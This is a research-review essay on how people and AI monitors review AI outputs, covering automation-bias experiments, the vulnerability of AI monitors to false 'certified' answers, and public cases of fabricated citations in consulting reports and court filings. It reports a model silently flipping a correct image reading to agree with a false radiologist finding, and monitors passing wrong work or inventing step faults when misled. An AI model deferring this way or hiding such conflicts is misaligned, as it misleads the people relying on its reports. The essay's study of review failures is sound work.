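Reviewers can catch the first two kinds of error just by comparing the sentence with the table, but to catch the third they must understand what the figure is supposed to measure. The same weakness led participants to reject a correct answer. Only 21% accepted a suggestion that was right for a technical reason to do with how companies count emissions from electricity. An office reviewer is therefore likely to catch a misquoted contract clause much more often than a correctly quoted clause that doesn't apply.

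Overall, participants were right about 66% to 68% of the time on the seven tables that counted towards their score. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected every suggestion without reading it would have scored 57%. On average, participants spent 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, so they did not slow down when a suggestion was wrong.

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correcting takes more effort. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, accuracy was unchanged. The extra effort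 made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, which is a problem where a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary correction.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who had viewed AI more favourably in a survey a week earlier missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall despite rejecting more correct suggestions. Fewer than half the participants had taken the survey, and attitudes were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Because the bonus was so small, this is only weak evidence against the idea that people miss errors because they have no incentive to check.

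### What raises a reader's trust

A reviewer can see the evidence in a table of emissions, but when she checks a chatbot's answer she often has only the model's own explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from that explanation. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

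The researchers calculated the model's confidence in its answer from its token probabilities. They then had the model write an explanation and asked participants how likely the answer was to be right. In their illustration of the method, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well the reader's confidence does. There is a discrimination gap if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than the reader's does.

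Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when given ordinary explanations. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how certain the explanations sounded and how long they were. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even though the answers were no more likely to be right. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's own confidence.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates how much people overestimate the models' accuracy. To get a wide range of confidence, the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A participant who expected them to be as accurate as a typical chatbot would have overestimated them for that reason alone. The choice of questions cannot explain the effect of length, which the researchers controlled. The study also used old models, and most participants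 knew little about the subjects, though the same is true of a reviewer who has to judge an answer outside her field.

Seeing a system fail reduces trust, though perhaps less than it should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then stated how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram if they would receive 50 cents when it succeeded. Someone who expects the tool to succeed with probability p should pay at most 50 × p cents.

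| Failures seen | Average bid | Highest sensible bid if the same success rate continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

When the success rate fell from 90% to 50%, the bids fell by six cents, whereas the sensible maximum fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have expected less success than they had seen, which would have made the record matter less. The difference in trust after failures on easy diagrams and failures on hard ones (23 cents compared with 25) was not statistically significant, although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to do more damage.

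In Beck and colleagues' experiment, early failures had no detectable effect. Participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start did as well on the remaining seven tables as those who saw three right ones. But participants did not receive the correct answers during the task, so some may not have noticed that the early suggestions were wrong.

### AI monitors with and without the answer

An organisation that can't check every output by hand may use a monitor, a second model that reads the first model's working and flags errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having the right answer makes a monitor better at checking the reasoning, or only at checking the answer. The eight monitors ranged from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5.

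Three leading models each answered 79 physics questions in numbered steps. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues also used. The models made all the errors in these solutions themselves. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the steps.

Each monitor judged every solution twice, first without the answer and then with an answer labelled in the prompt as known to be correct. The prompt included a warning that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. The table gives averages over the eight monitors.

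| | Without the answer | With the certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with an error that the monitors flagged | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Solutions without an error that they passed | 65.5% | 75.7% |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of the two rows above) | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Errors for which they named the right step | 26.1% | 37.9% |

Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers. The share of these that monitors flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points, to at least 85.5% for every monitor. For the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to about 44%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the certified answer may have done no harm on these solutions, but there is no sign that it helped.

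The combined score can be misleading, because a program can score well without checking any reasoning. Suppose a program flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the certified one. It catches all 83 wrong answers and none of the 24 hidden errors, or 83 out of 107 (77.6%). It raises no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888. This is better than the monitors' average when they were given the certified answer.

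False alarms are also a serious problem when monitors check answers already known to be right. Without the certified answer, an average monitor would flag about 12 of the 24 solutions with hidden errors, but also about 45 of the 130 clean ones, so nearly four in five of its flags on right answers would be wrong. The best monitor, Fable 5, wrongly flagged only about 4% of clean solutions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 92% of them and about as large a share of everything else.

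### Swapping the certified answer

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from the other 24 in many ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also tested seven of the monitors while keeping the solution the same and changing only the certified answer.

Monitors reviewed 82 solutions with wrong answers after being told that each wrong answer was the known correct one. The share they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact step with the first error before it saw any answer. It passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, but in only two when given the true one.

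Yeadon and colleagues also ran the reverse test on 50 error-free solutions, telling the monitors that a different, wrong answer was correct. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitor cited a step in the middle of the solution, not the final answer. Someone reading such a report would see an objection to a specific step and might well believe that it came from checking the physics.

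Stronger monitors were no less vulnerable. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions with wrong answers when it was given no answer, but only 19.2% when it was given the false certificate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the benchmark and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. They acknowledge that it is reasonable for a monitor to trust an answer that its instructions describe as correct. However, if an organisation has a monitor check answers against an outdated price list, the monitor could approve outdated answers and invent faults in current ones.

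Roy and colleagues found that AI systems also gave up correct readings of medical images. In their small pilot, a model answered a yes-or-no question about an image, then received a false finding and answered again. Claude Opus 5 changed its right answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model had called, and in 10 of the 13 when the finding came as a quotation from a radiologist. The two versions differed in format as well as in supposed source, so either could explain the gap.

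The models' explanations almost never mentioned the conflict with the false finding. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first wrote that the patient's diaphragm had its normal dome shape. After it was given the false finding, it wrote that the dome was lost, in agreement with the radiologist. Someone who read only the final explanation would have taken it for an independent reading of the image and might have counted it as a second opinion.

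### The 24 right answers with an error

The results on hidden errors rest on only 24 solutions, which were hard to identify. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models debated all 237. The two groups agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but when both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label, and his decision determined the label for 16 of the 24. The labellers also had the reference answers, which may have led them to miss some errors behind right answers, as the monitors did.

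The group is also a poor test of whether monitors catch answers that are right for the wrong reasons. Yeadon and colleagues looked at how each error related to the answer.

| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| The model repaired it, or made it while exploring an approach | 8 |
| It concerned an extra claim that the answer didn't need | 7 |
| It was a slip in calculation that didn't change the answer | 7 |
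| The argument for the answer failed | 2 |

In one of the last two, the question was whether a particular frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model said "down" because the sound gets weaker. Loudness was irrelevant, but the answer was right because the mute adds weight, which lowers the frequency. The same reasoning would give a wrong answer for a change that made the sound weaker and raised the frequency.

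Two of the 154 right answers (1.3%) were unsupported, far fewer than the one in five that Ren and colleagues' judge flagged among stronger models' right answers. The definitions explain much of the difference. Yeadon and colleagues counted a step as an error only if it was false, so they did not count plausible claims that the model left unproved. Many of Ren and colleagues' shortcuts are claims of that kind. A model that recalls the right formula when it should have derived it could complete this test with no errors recorded. The monitors had instructions to look for false statements, so their results don't show whether they would notice a missing argument.

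### The correct answer trap

Teachers meet the same difficulty when they mark homework. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied 20,964 answers from pupils on a mathematics platform, each with an explanation. A pupil asked for (−8) − (−5) might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer must be −3 because the numbers are negative. The answer is right, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. Expert raters had identified 343 right answers with flawed reasoning, about 1.6% of all the answers. Two questions accounted for 71% of these, because their numbers happened to make a common mistake give the right answer.

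The best model Imran and Bulathwela tested, Gemini 3 Flash, recognised the misconception in 51 of 61 right answers with flawed reasoning (83.6%). A small model trained for the task recognised 57%, though it was almost perfect when the final answer was wrong. Gemini also wrongly flagged 6% of answers with sound reasoning. Because flawed reasoning was rare, they estimate about four false alarms for every genuine detection. They seem to have applied the 6% to wrong answers too. If the teacher screens only right answers, their figures give two to three false alarms per genuine detection, which is still too many for the model to screen pupils' work on its own.

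They then tested Gemini on other models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. People had already checked these solutions step by step. Gemini detected reasoning errors in 93.5% of 200 solutions with wrong answers, but in only 83% of 200 with right ones, even though its instructions explicitly mentioned right answers with flawed reasoning. The sample is much larger than Yeadon and colleagues' 24, and the result supports the view that a right answer makes errors harder for a model to detect.

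The 83% detection rate doesn't mean that AI reviewers are generally good at this. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the competition problems, and a monitor that flagged nearly everything would detect more. The competition problems were also easier than Yeadon and colleagues' physics questions, on which an average monitor without the certified answer flagged only about half of the hidden errors.

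### People and right answers with unsound grounds

None of these experiments with people measured how often reviewers rejected right answers with unsound grounds. The physicians, radiologists and online workers had to notice wrong conclusions. Steyvers and colleagues had people read explanations but asked only whether the answer was right, so someone who said "yes" to a right answer with a worthless explanation would have been marked correct.

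The closest evidence is a 2024 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, which Beck and colleagues cite as finding that misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. This finding doesn't measure how often people notice that an explanation is bad.

The people who labelled the data for the two tests of machines did find flawed reasoning behind right answers, but their labels served as the standard, so nobody measured how much they had missed. A pilot by Yeadon and colleagues suggests that the task is hard for people too. Six trained annotators each checked the same 18 solutions. Any two of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step had the first error. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and two annotators can agree because both overlooked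 the same flaw.

An experiment could test this by giving reviewers only right answers, some with a sound argument and some with a flawed one, and counting how many of each they reject. Both counts are necessary because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every bad argument. The experiment would also need to tell half the reviewers in advance that the answers are right, because people who know this may stop reading early, and in many organisations reviewers look at the reasoning only after checking the answer.

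## How have confident errors got through review in organisations?

Organisations rarely know how many errors their reviewers miss, unlike researchers who plant errors in an experiment. Evidence of failed reviews outside the laboratory therefore comes mainly from errors that became public. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are well documented. Four involve documents by large accounting and consulting firms, two from Deloitte and one each from EY Canada and KPMG. The fifth involves a bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), which admitted its mistakes in a letter to the court. GPTZero, which exposed the EY and KPMG errors, sells software for detecting AI-written text.

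| Document | Released | Time until the errors came out | Who found them | What the organisation did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, welfare report for Australia | July 2025 | Three months at most | A researcher | Corrected the report and repaid part of the fee |
| Deloitte, health report for Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 | Six months | A news outlet | Promised to correct citations |
| EY Canada, report on loyalty schemes | 2025 | At least four months | GPTZero | Withdrew the report and began a review |
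| KPMG, report on AI agents | October 2025 | About eight months | GPTZero, and organisations described in the report | Withdrew the report and began a review |
| Sullivan & Cromwell, court motion | 9 April 2026 | One week | The opposing law firm | Apologised, filed a corrected motion and rechecked its other filings |

### Deloitte's reports for two governments

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes both of Deloitte's cases. The Australian report, 237 pages on enforcing welfare rules, cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quote from a federal court judgment. After a researcher pointed this out, a revised version appeared on the government's website, in which Deloitte admitted using Azure OpenAI, a service that gives companies access to OpenAI's models.

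The A$440,000 often cited in this case was Deloitte's fee, not its refund. Paoli says the report cost US$290,000, about A$440,000 at late-2025 exchange rates, and describes the refund as partial.

The Canadian report was 526 pages long and cost the province just under C$1.6 million. The *Independent*, a Canadian news outlet, found that the report based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on invented papers and credited real researchers with work they hadn't done. One of these researchers, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, said the paper cited under her name did not exist and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations", not to write the report. In the two statements Paoli quotes, Deloitte did not explain how it had checked its references.

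Deloitte said in both cases that correcting the citations did not affect the findings. This may be true, but it isn't very reassuring. If the conclusions about cost-effectiveness rested on the invented papers, they are now unsupported. If they rested on something else, the citations gave the government a false picture of the evidence for them. The recommendations could still be good, but a reader of the original report had no way to tell.

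An American appeals court rejected a similar defence in October 2026 and sent the case to a different judge. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a federal court in Mississippi had issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision, invented passages of legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The lower court acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool, but called the errors clerical and said they had not affected its core reasoning.

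### EY Canada and KPMG

The Indian Express reports that EY consultants in Canada wrote their report on loyalty schemes to market the firm's cybersecurity business. EY said the report was not connected to any client's project. GPTZero published its criticisms on 14 May 2026. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, GPTZero found that more than 70% of the report's 27 citations were made up or wrongly referenced. GPTZero reported 16 references as nonexistent and considered four more doubtful, which makes 20 of 27, or 74%. Lower figures count only the 16 nonexistent references.

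A reader could have spotted one error without opening any of the sources. EY's summary put the worldwide market for loyalty points at US$200 billion and claimed that 30% to 50% of points go unused, which would make the unused points worth $60 billion to $100 billion. A few pages later, the report valued the unused points alone at $200 billion and cited a McKinsey report that doesn't exist. GPTZero traced the figure to an obscure blog about financial technology. An Australian newspaper cited EY's report in a news story before EY withdrew it.

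Transport for London, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and the Swiss railway company complained to the *Financial Times* that KPMG's report on how organisations use AI agents had described their use of AI wrongly, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The report also credited the airline Emirates with a chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights. The Indian Express quotes GPTZero's correction that Sara is a robot assistant, not a chatbot, and can't change bookings.

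GPTZero found that only five of KPMG's 45 citations correctly pointed to the source they named. The others were misleading, partly fabricated or too vague to verify. KPMG said it expects staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". If GPTZero's count is right, a reviewer who checked two of the 45 citations at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one bad one. The chance was 94% for EY's report. A reviewer might have let a vague citation pass, but probably no one compared these reports with their sources before publication.

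GPTZero has a commercial interest in publicising such errors, but anyone can check the claim that a McKinsey report doesn't exist, and the four organisations' complaints independently support the criticisms of KPMG. GPTZero's interest matters more for the claim that AI caused the errors. Deloitte and Sullivan & Cromwell admitted using AI, but EY and KPMG neither confirmed nor denied it in the statements quoted in the press. A careless human author can also misattribute a statistic, but the invented sources make AI the most likely explanation.

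### Two failed checks at a law firm

The legal case shows most clearly how a review failed. Sullivan & Cromwell represented liquidators from the British Virgin Islands who wanted emergency powers over companies linked to the Prince Group, an alleged criminal enterprise. The firm had two safeguards against false citations in its motion. Its AI policy required lawyers to check every AI output independently and, before using AI tools, to complete two training modules that told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also required a separate review of citations in all legal work, whether or not anyone had used AI.

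The lawyers did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review missed the resulting errors. The firm recorded who had completed the training, but in its letter it mentioned no record of who had checked which citation. If the people doing the second review assumed that someone had already done the first, the two checks gave less protection than they seemed to. The lawyers may also have been short of time, because this was an emergency motion, although the firm did not offer that as an excuse.

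The letter lists corrections to 42 paragraphs, 21 in the motion and 21 in other documents from the same case. The firm said the other documents contained no AI-related errors, so it attributes the mistakes in half the corrected paragraphs to people. Most of those mistakes were minor, such as wrong paragraph numbers, but they suggest that the ordinary review was weak even where AI wasn't involved.

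Checking that each cited case exists would not have caught every error. The motion cited a real decision, *Team Systems*, and quoted it as finding that the defendants had "frustrated the trustee's ability to determine their location", meaning the location of the assets. The correction replaces this with a weaker passage, saying that the conduct gave "cause for concern" that assets might be moved or hidden. To catch that error, a reviewer had to open the decision and look for the quoted words.

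Another correction concerned the law. The motion included a request for some relief *ex parte*, meaning without first hearing the other side. It cited section 1519(b) of the US Bankruptcy Code as expressly permitting this, and quoted the words "on an ex parte basis". The corrected motion drops that claim. Judge Glenn records in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* that the companies opposing the motion had argued that the code contains no such permission.

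Those companies' lawyers, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. They had a strong motive to look up every citation, which may be why the errors lasted a week instead of months. But the Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) quotes the legal journalist David Lat, who had reported AI errors in one of Boies Schiller's own filings in 2025. He adds that the firm later failed to catch errors in a filing by lawyers it was working with. Two or three incidents can't establish a pattern, but lawyers may read an opponent's citations more sceptically than a colleague's.

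On 23 April, after a hearing, Judge Glenn granted the corrected motion in an opinion that does not mention the AI errors. By then the liquidators had narrowed their request, but the main part of it succeeded without the false citations. If nobody had checked and the judge had granted the original motion, the firm would have counted it as a success, and the false grounds would have stayed in the record.

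### Counting false citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early court case, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

*AI Hallucination Cases* is Charlotin's worldwide database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out mere allegations, apart from some cases Charlotin includes at his discretion. Judge Glenn's opinion would not meet this standard, so the database can miss even a case in which the firm has admitted the error.

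| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The two 2025 totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The latest total comes from Vaquill AI, a legal technology company, which counted 1,492 of the cases as American. A British barrister's separate tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

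It is unclear whether the problem is still growing. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a legal scholar's finding that cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Both reports can be true, because a high first quarter could outweigh a fall in the second. A database can also keep growing while new cases decline if its editor is still adding older decisions. Recent quarters may look low because the editor has not yet received some of their decisions.

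The totals are also a poor measure of failed review in organisations, because most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Legal Reader describes an analysis by LawDistrict, a legal documents company, that put the share of such people at 60% in American cases. Someone who argues their own case usually has no colleague to check the brief, so these cases reveal little about whether a colleague would have caught the error.

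### Counting false citations in medical papers

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, measured how often invented references get past reviewers at biomedical journals. The researchers searched 2.47 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and took the 97.1 million references that had an identification number from PubMed, an index of medical research. They compared each reference with the PubMed record for its number. A language model then separated likely inventions from ordinary slips, such as a shortened title. The researchers searched four databases for the likely inventions and called a reference fabricated only if it appeared in none of them.

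They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers therefore rose about tenfold. The twelvefold rise in the headlines refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

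Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found that 91% of the references the method flagged as fabricated were in fact fabricated. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references would be false alarms. Nobody measured how many fabrications the method missed, and there could be many. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. An invented paper has no PubMed number, so the method could detect a reference to one only if the reference carried another paper's number.

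The study also can't show that AI caused the rise. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers name two other possible causes, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake research for sale. The timing fits the spread of language models, but paper mills also use these models.

### Errors that stay hidden

Invented references dominate the public cases partly because they are easy to expose. An outsider can search for a title in a minute, without access to the organisation's files, and can prove to a journalist that the reference is invented. Showing that a consultant recommended the wrong staffing policy would take expertise, data and perhaps several years of results, and the consultant could still call it a difference of opinion. infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026) quotes a researcher,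 Hosseini, who calls the *Lancet* findings "low-hanging fruit". He considers real references that AI has used inaccurately or selectively a bigger problem, and says that "we are far from being able to even detect them".

To see how much this can mislead, suppose a firm issues 1,000 documents, of which 170 have one of three flaws.

| Flaw | Documents | Share that outsiders expose | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
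| Invented references | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Errors of judgement | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Right conclusions on unsound grounds | 50 | 0% | 0 |

Invented references account for 12% of the flawed documents but 10 of the 12 public cases (83%). A manager who learned about AI errors from the news would guard against the rarest of the three kinds of flaw. None of the public cases involves a right conclusion reached on unsound grounds, because nothing goes wrong that would prompt anyone to check.

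Court records give a little evidence that closer checking finds errors other than fabricated citations. Opposing lawyers have a reason to read the cases cited against them, and of the 3,609 errors in LawDistrict's analysis, only 53% were fabricated citations, while 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Consulting reports seldom have a reader with the same motive, so misdescribed sources probably go unnoticed in them more often than the public cases suggest.

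The cases also don't show how often review fails, at consulting firms or elsewhere. Nobody outside Deloitte or KPMG knows how many documents their staff wrote with AI in 2025, or how many errors their reviewers caught before publication. GPTZero's two findings don't show this either, because its researchers chose which reports to examine and had a strong incentive to publish the worst.

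## What review practice do the evidence and the rules support?

An organisation can't learn from the public cases how many errors its own reviewers miss, so it has to measure that itself. It can also change what reviewers see before they judge an output. Researchers have tested several such measures against confident errors, with some success. Measures against right answers given for wrong reasons are supported mainly by reasoning rather than tests, and few laws or standards require or recommend them.

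### A warning signal from other models

A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show which answers need checking, so reviewers need a different signal. The team that had given physicians flawed advice from ChatGPT tested one such signal in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation on each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

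A control group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. Scorers who didn't know each physician's group marked the diagnostic reasoning. The physicians who saw the accuracy signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

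That average covers all six cases. If the signals helped only on the three with errors, the gain on those was about 15 points, but the signals may also have encouraged physicians to follow the sound recommendations. The same physicians received both signals, so the overall result can't show which signal helped. The case rating is more likely to have helped, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and gave physicians no reason to check one case before another. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the result needs a second trial.

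A deployer could copy the case rating by making a few extra model calls per output. The rating would miss any error that all the models share, for example when they all read the same outdated lease.

### Telling the reviewer the true error rate

Half the recommendations in that trial were wrong, so a good benchmark score would have overstated ChatGPT's accuracy on those cases. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how a misleading record affects reviewers. All the reviewers were the same AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results don't show how people would behave.

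The model reviewed 40 short briefs, each with nine financial figures on three companies. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in 12 of them. The model could look up lines in the companies' published accounts. Under its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost, and each error that reached the client counted as 10 hours lost.

| What the prompt gave as the error rate | Reviews with no lookup | Briefs that went out with a wrong figure |
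|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 3% | 29 of 40 | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat the record as unverified | At least 26 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

The reviewer's arithmetic was sound. Nine lookups take 27 minutes. At an error rate of 3%, skipping them loses 0.03 × 600 = 18 minutes on average, so skipping saves time. At 30%, skipping loses 180 minutes on average. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so every error that got through did so because the reviewer hadn't looked.

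The instruction to distrust the record hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but checked nothing. Lijo cites a study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which warnings about misleading information also failed, but removing the information restored the reviewer's ability to find faults. An organisation should therefore leave a supplier's accuracy figure out of its reviewer's prompt unless it has confirmed the figure.

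This is a small study by one independent researcher, who fixed the analysis in advance but did not register it externally. People are seldom given the costs of checking in writing, and they may react less strongly to a number. But many organisations now use AI reviewers with instructions of this kind, and the result is directly relevant to them.

Lijo also works out how much a wrong belief about the error rate should cost a reviewer who otherwise behaves sensibly. Suppose an error takes κ minutes to find on average, R minutes to repair, and c minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking pays only if the error rate q is above a threshold:

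q† = κ / (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. The table applies the formula to a system whose true error rate is 9%.

| Error rate the reviewer believes | Checking time | Outputs that go out with an error | Extra cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.3 minutes | 8.5% | 33.5 minutes |
| 9% (true) | 11.8 minutes | 0.85% | 0 |
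| 90% | 23.3 minutes | 0.08% | 7.0 minutes |

Underestimating the error rate tenfold costs almost five times as much as overestimating it tenfold, so an organisation that is unsure of the rate should tell its reviewers the higher figure. The formula also implies that, as long as the model's error rate stays above the threshold, making the model more accurate won't reduce the 0.85% of outputs that go out with an error, because reviewers will respond to the better record by checking less.

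These conclusions rest on assumptions about how people search for errors, and the experiment only partly supports them. The formula predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate, but the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, switching from one to the other at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. A small mistake in the stated rate could therefore stop the reviewer from checking at all.

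### Several checkers

Different AI reviewers find different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to nine versions of general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. Some errors were false statements, and others were deletions, such as a missing sentence on how the researchers calculated their main measure.

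The table shows some of the results. The last row adds up the comments from all 11 systems without removing duplicates.

| System | Errors found | Comments per paper | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 51 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 36 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 31 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 23 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 20 | $0.03 |
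| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 13 | subscription |
| All systems together | 93 | 364 | |

The general-purpose models alone found 91 errors between them. Three runs of the same model found no errors that a single run had missed, so the gain came from using different models. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a second model rarely repeats the errors that the first makes consistently.

All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful referee would ask about this, but no system did. An organisation could give reviewers a list of what each kind of document must contain, so that they look for omissions as well as false statements, but Litvak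 didn't test such a list.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the benchmark can't show whether several checkers are worth using. He couldn't count every comment that didn't match a planted error as false, because the original papers had flaws of their own. A language model decided which comments matched, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. Somebody would also have to read the comments. At one minute each, 364 comments take six hours per paper, compared with 51 minutes for GPT-5.5's alone. A deployer should therefore measure how many of each checker's comments are correct before adding another checker.

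A cheap model with a reviewer can also cost more than a better model working alone. Lijo compared briefs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and reviewed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with briefs that Sonnet wrote alone. On the 20 sets of accounts, the final briefs from both arrangements were free of errors. But the reviewed Haiku briefs were 2.2 times as expensive as the ones Sonnet wrote by itself, and they needed 3.2 times as much time.

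### Finding unsound grounds

More checkers and better error rates help reviewers find false answers, but reviewers who check only whether an answer is right will still accept a right answer with bad support. Four other measures address the support, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A reviewer can judge the reasoning before she sees the answer. A colleague or a program removes the final result, and she records whether each step follows before she compares the result with a reference. The evidence for this is indirect. AI monitors that received a certified answer found no more of the flawed steps behind right answers than monitors without one, and nobody has tested the procedure with people. The reviewer must also be able to follow the argument, and she will raise some false alarms, which she should record separately from errors in the answer.

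A reviewer can also demand evidence that she can check herself. For a factual claim, this means the source's exact words and the page number; for a calculation, the inputs and the formula; and for code, it may mean a test that anyone can run. The model's explanation may still be unfaithful, but that matters less because the evidence gives her own grounds for accepting the answer. But she learns little about how the model will do on the next case, since it may have reached this answer by a shortcut and found the evidence afterwards.

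Lijo's formula gives one reason to expect this measure to work. If good references cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to two, the threshold falls from 0.85% to 0.34%, and so does the share of outputs that go out with an error. Lijo hasn't tested this prediction. Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, argues that companies designed their traditional reviews to catch human errors, and that checking sources by hand would have exposed the invented references in the Deloitte and KPMG reports. This is almost certainly right for references that don't exist, though a misquoted source takes longer to expose.

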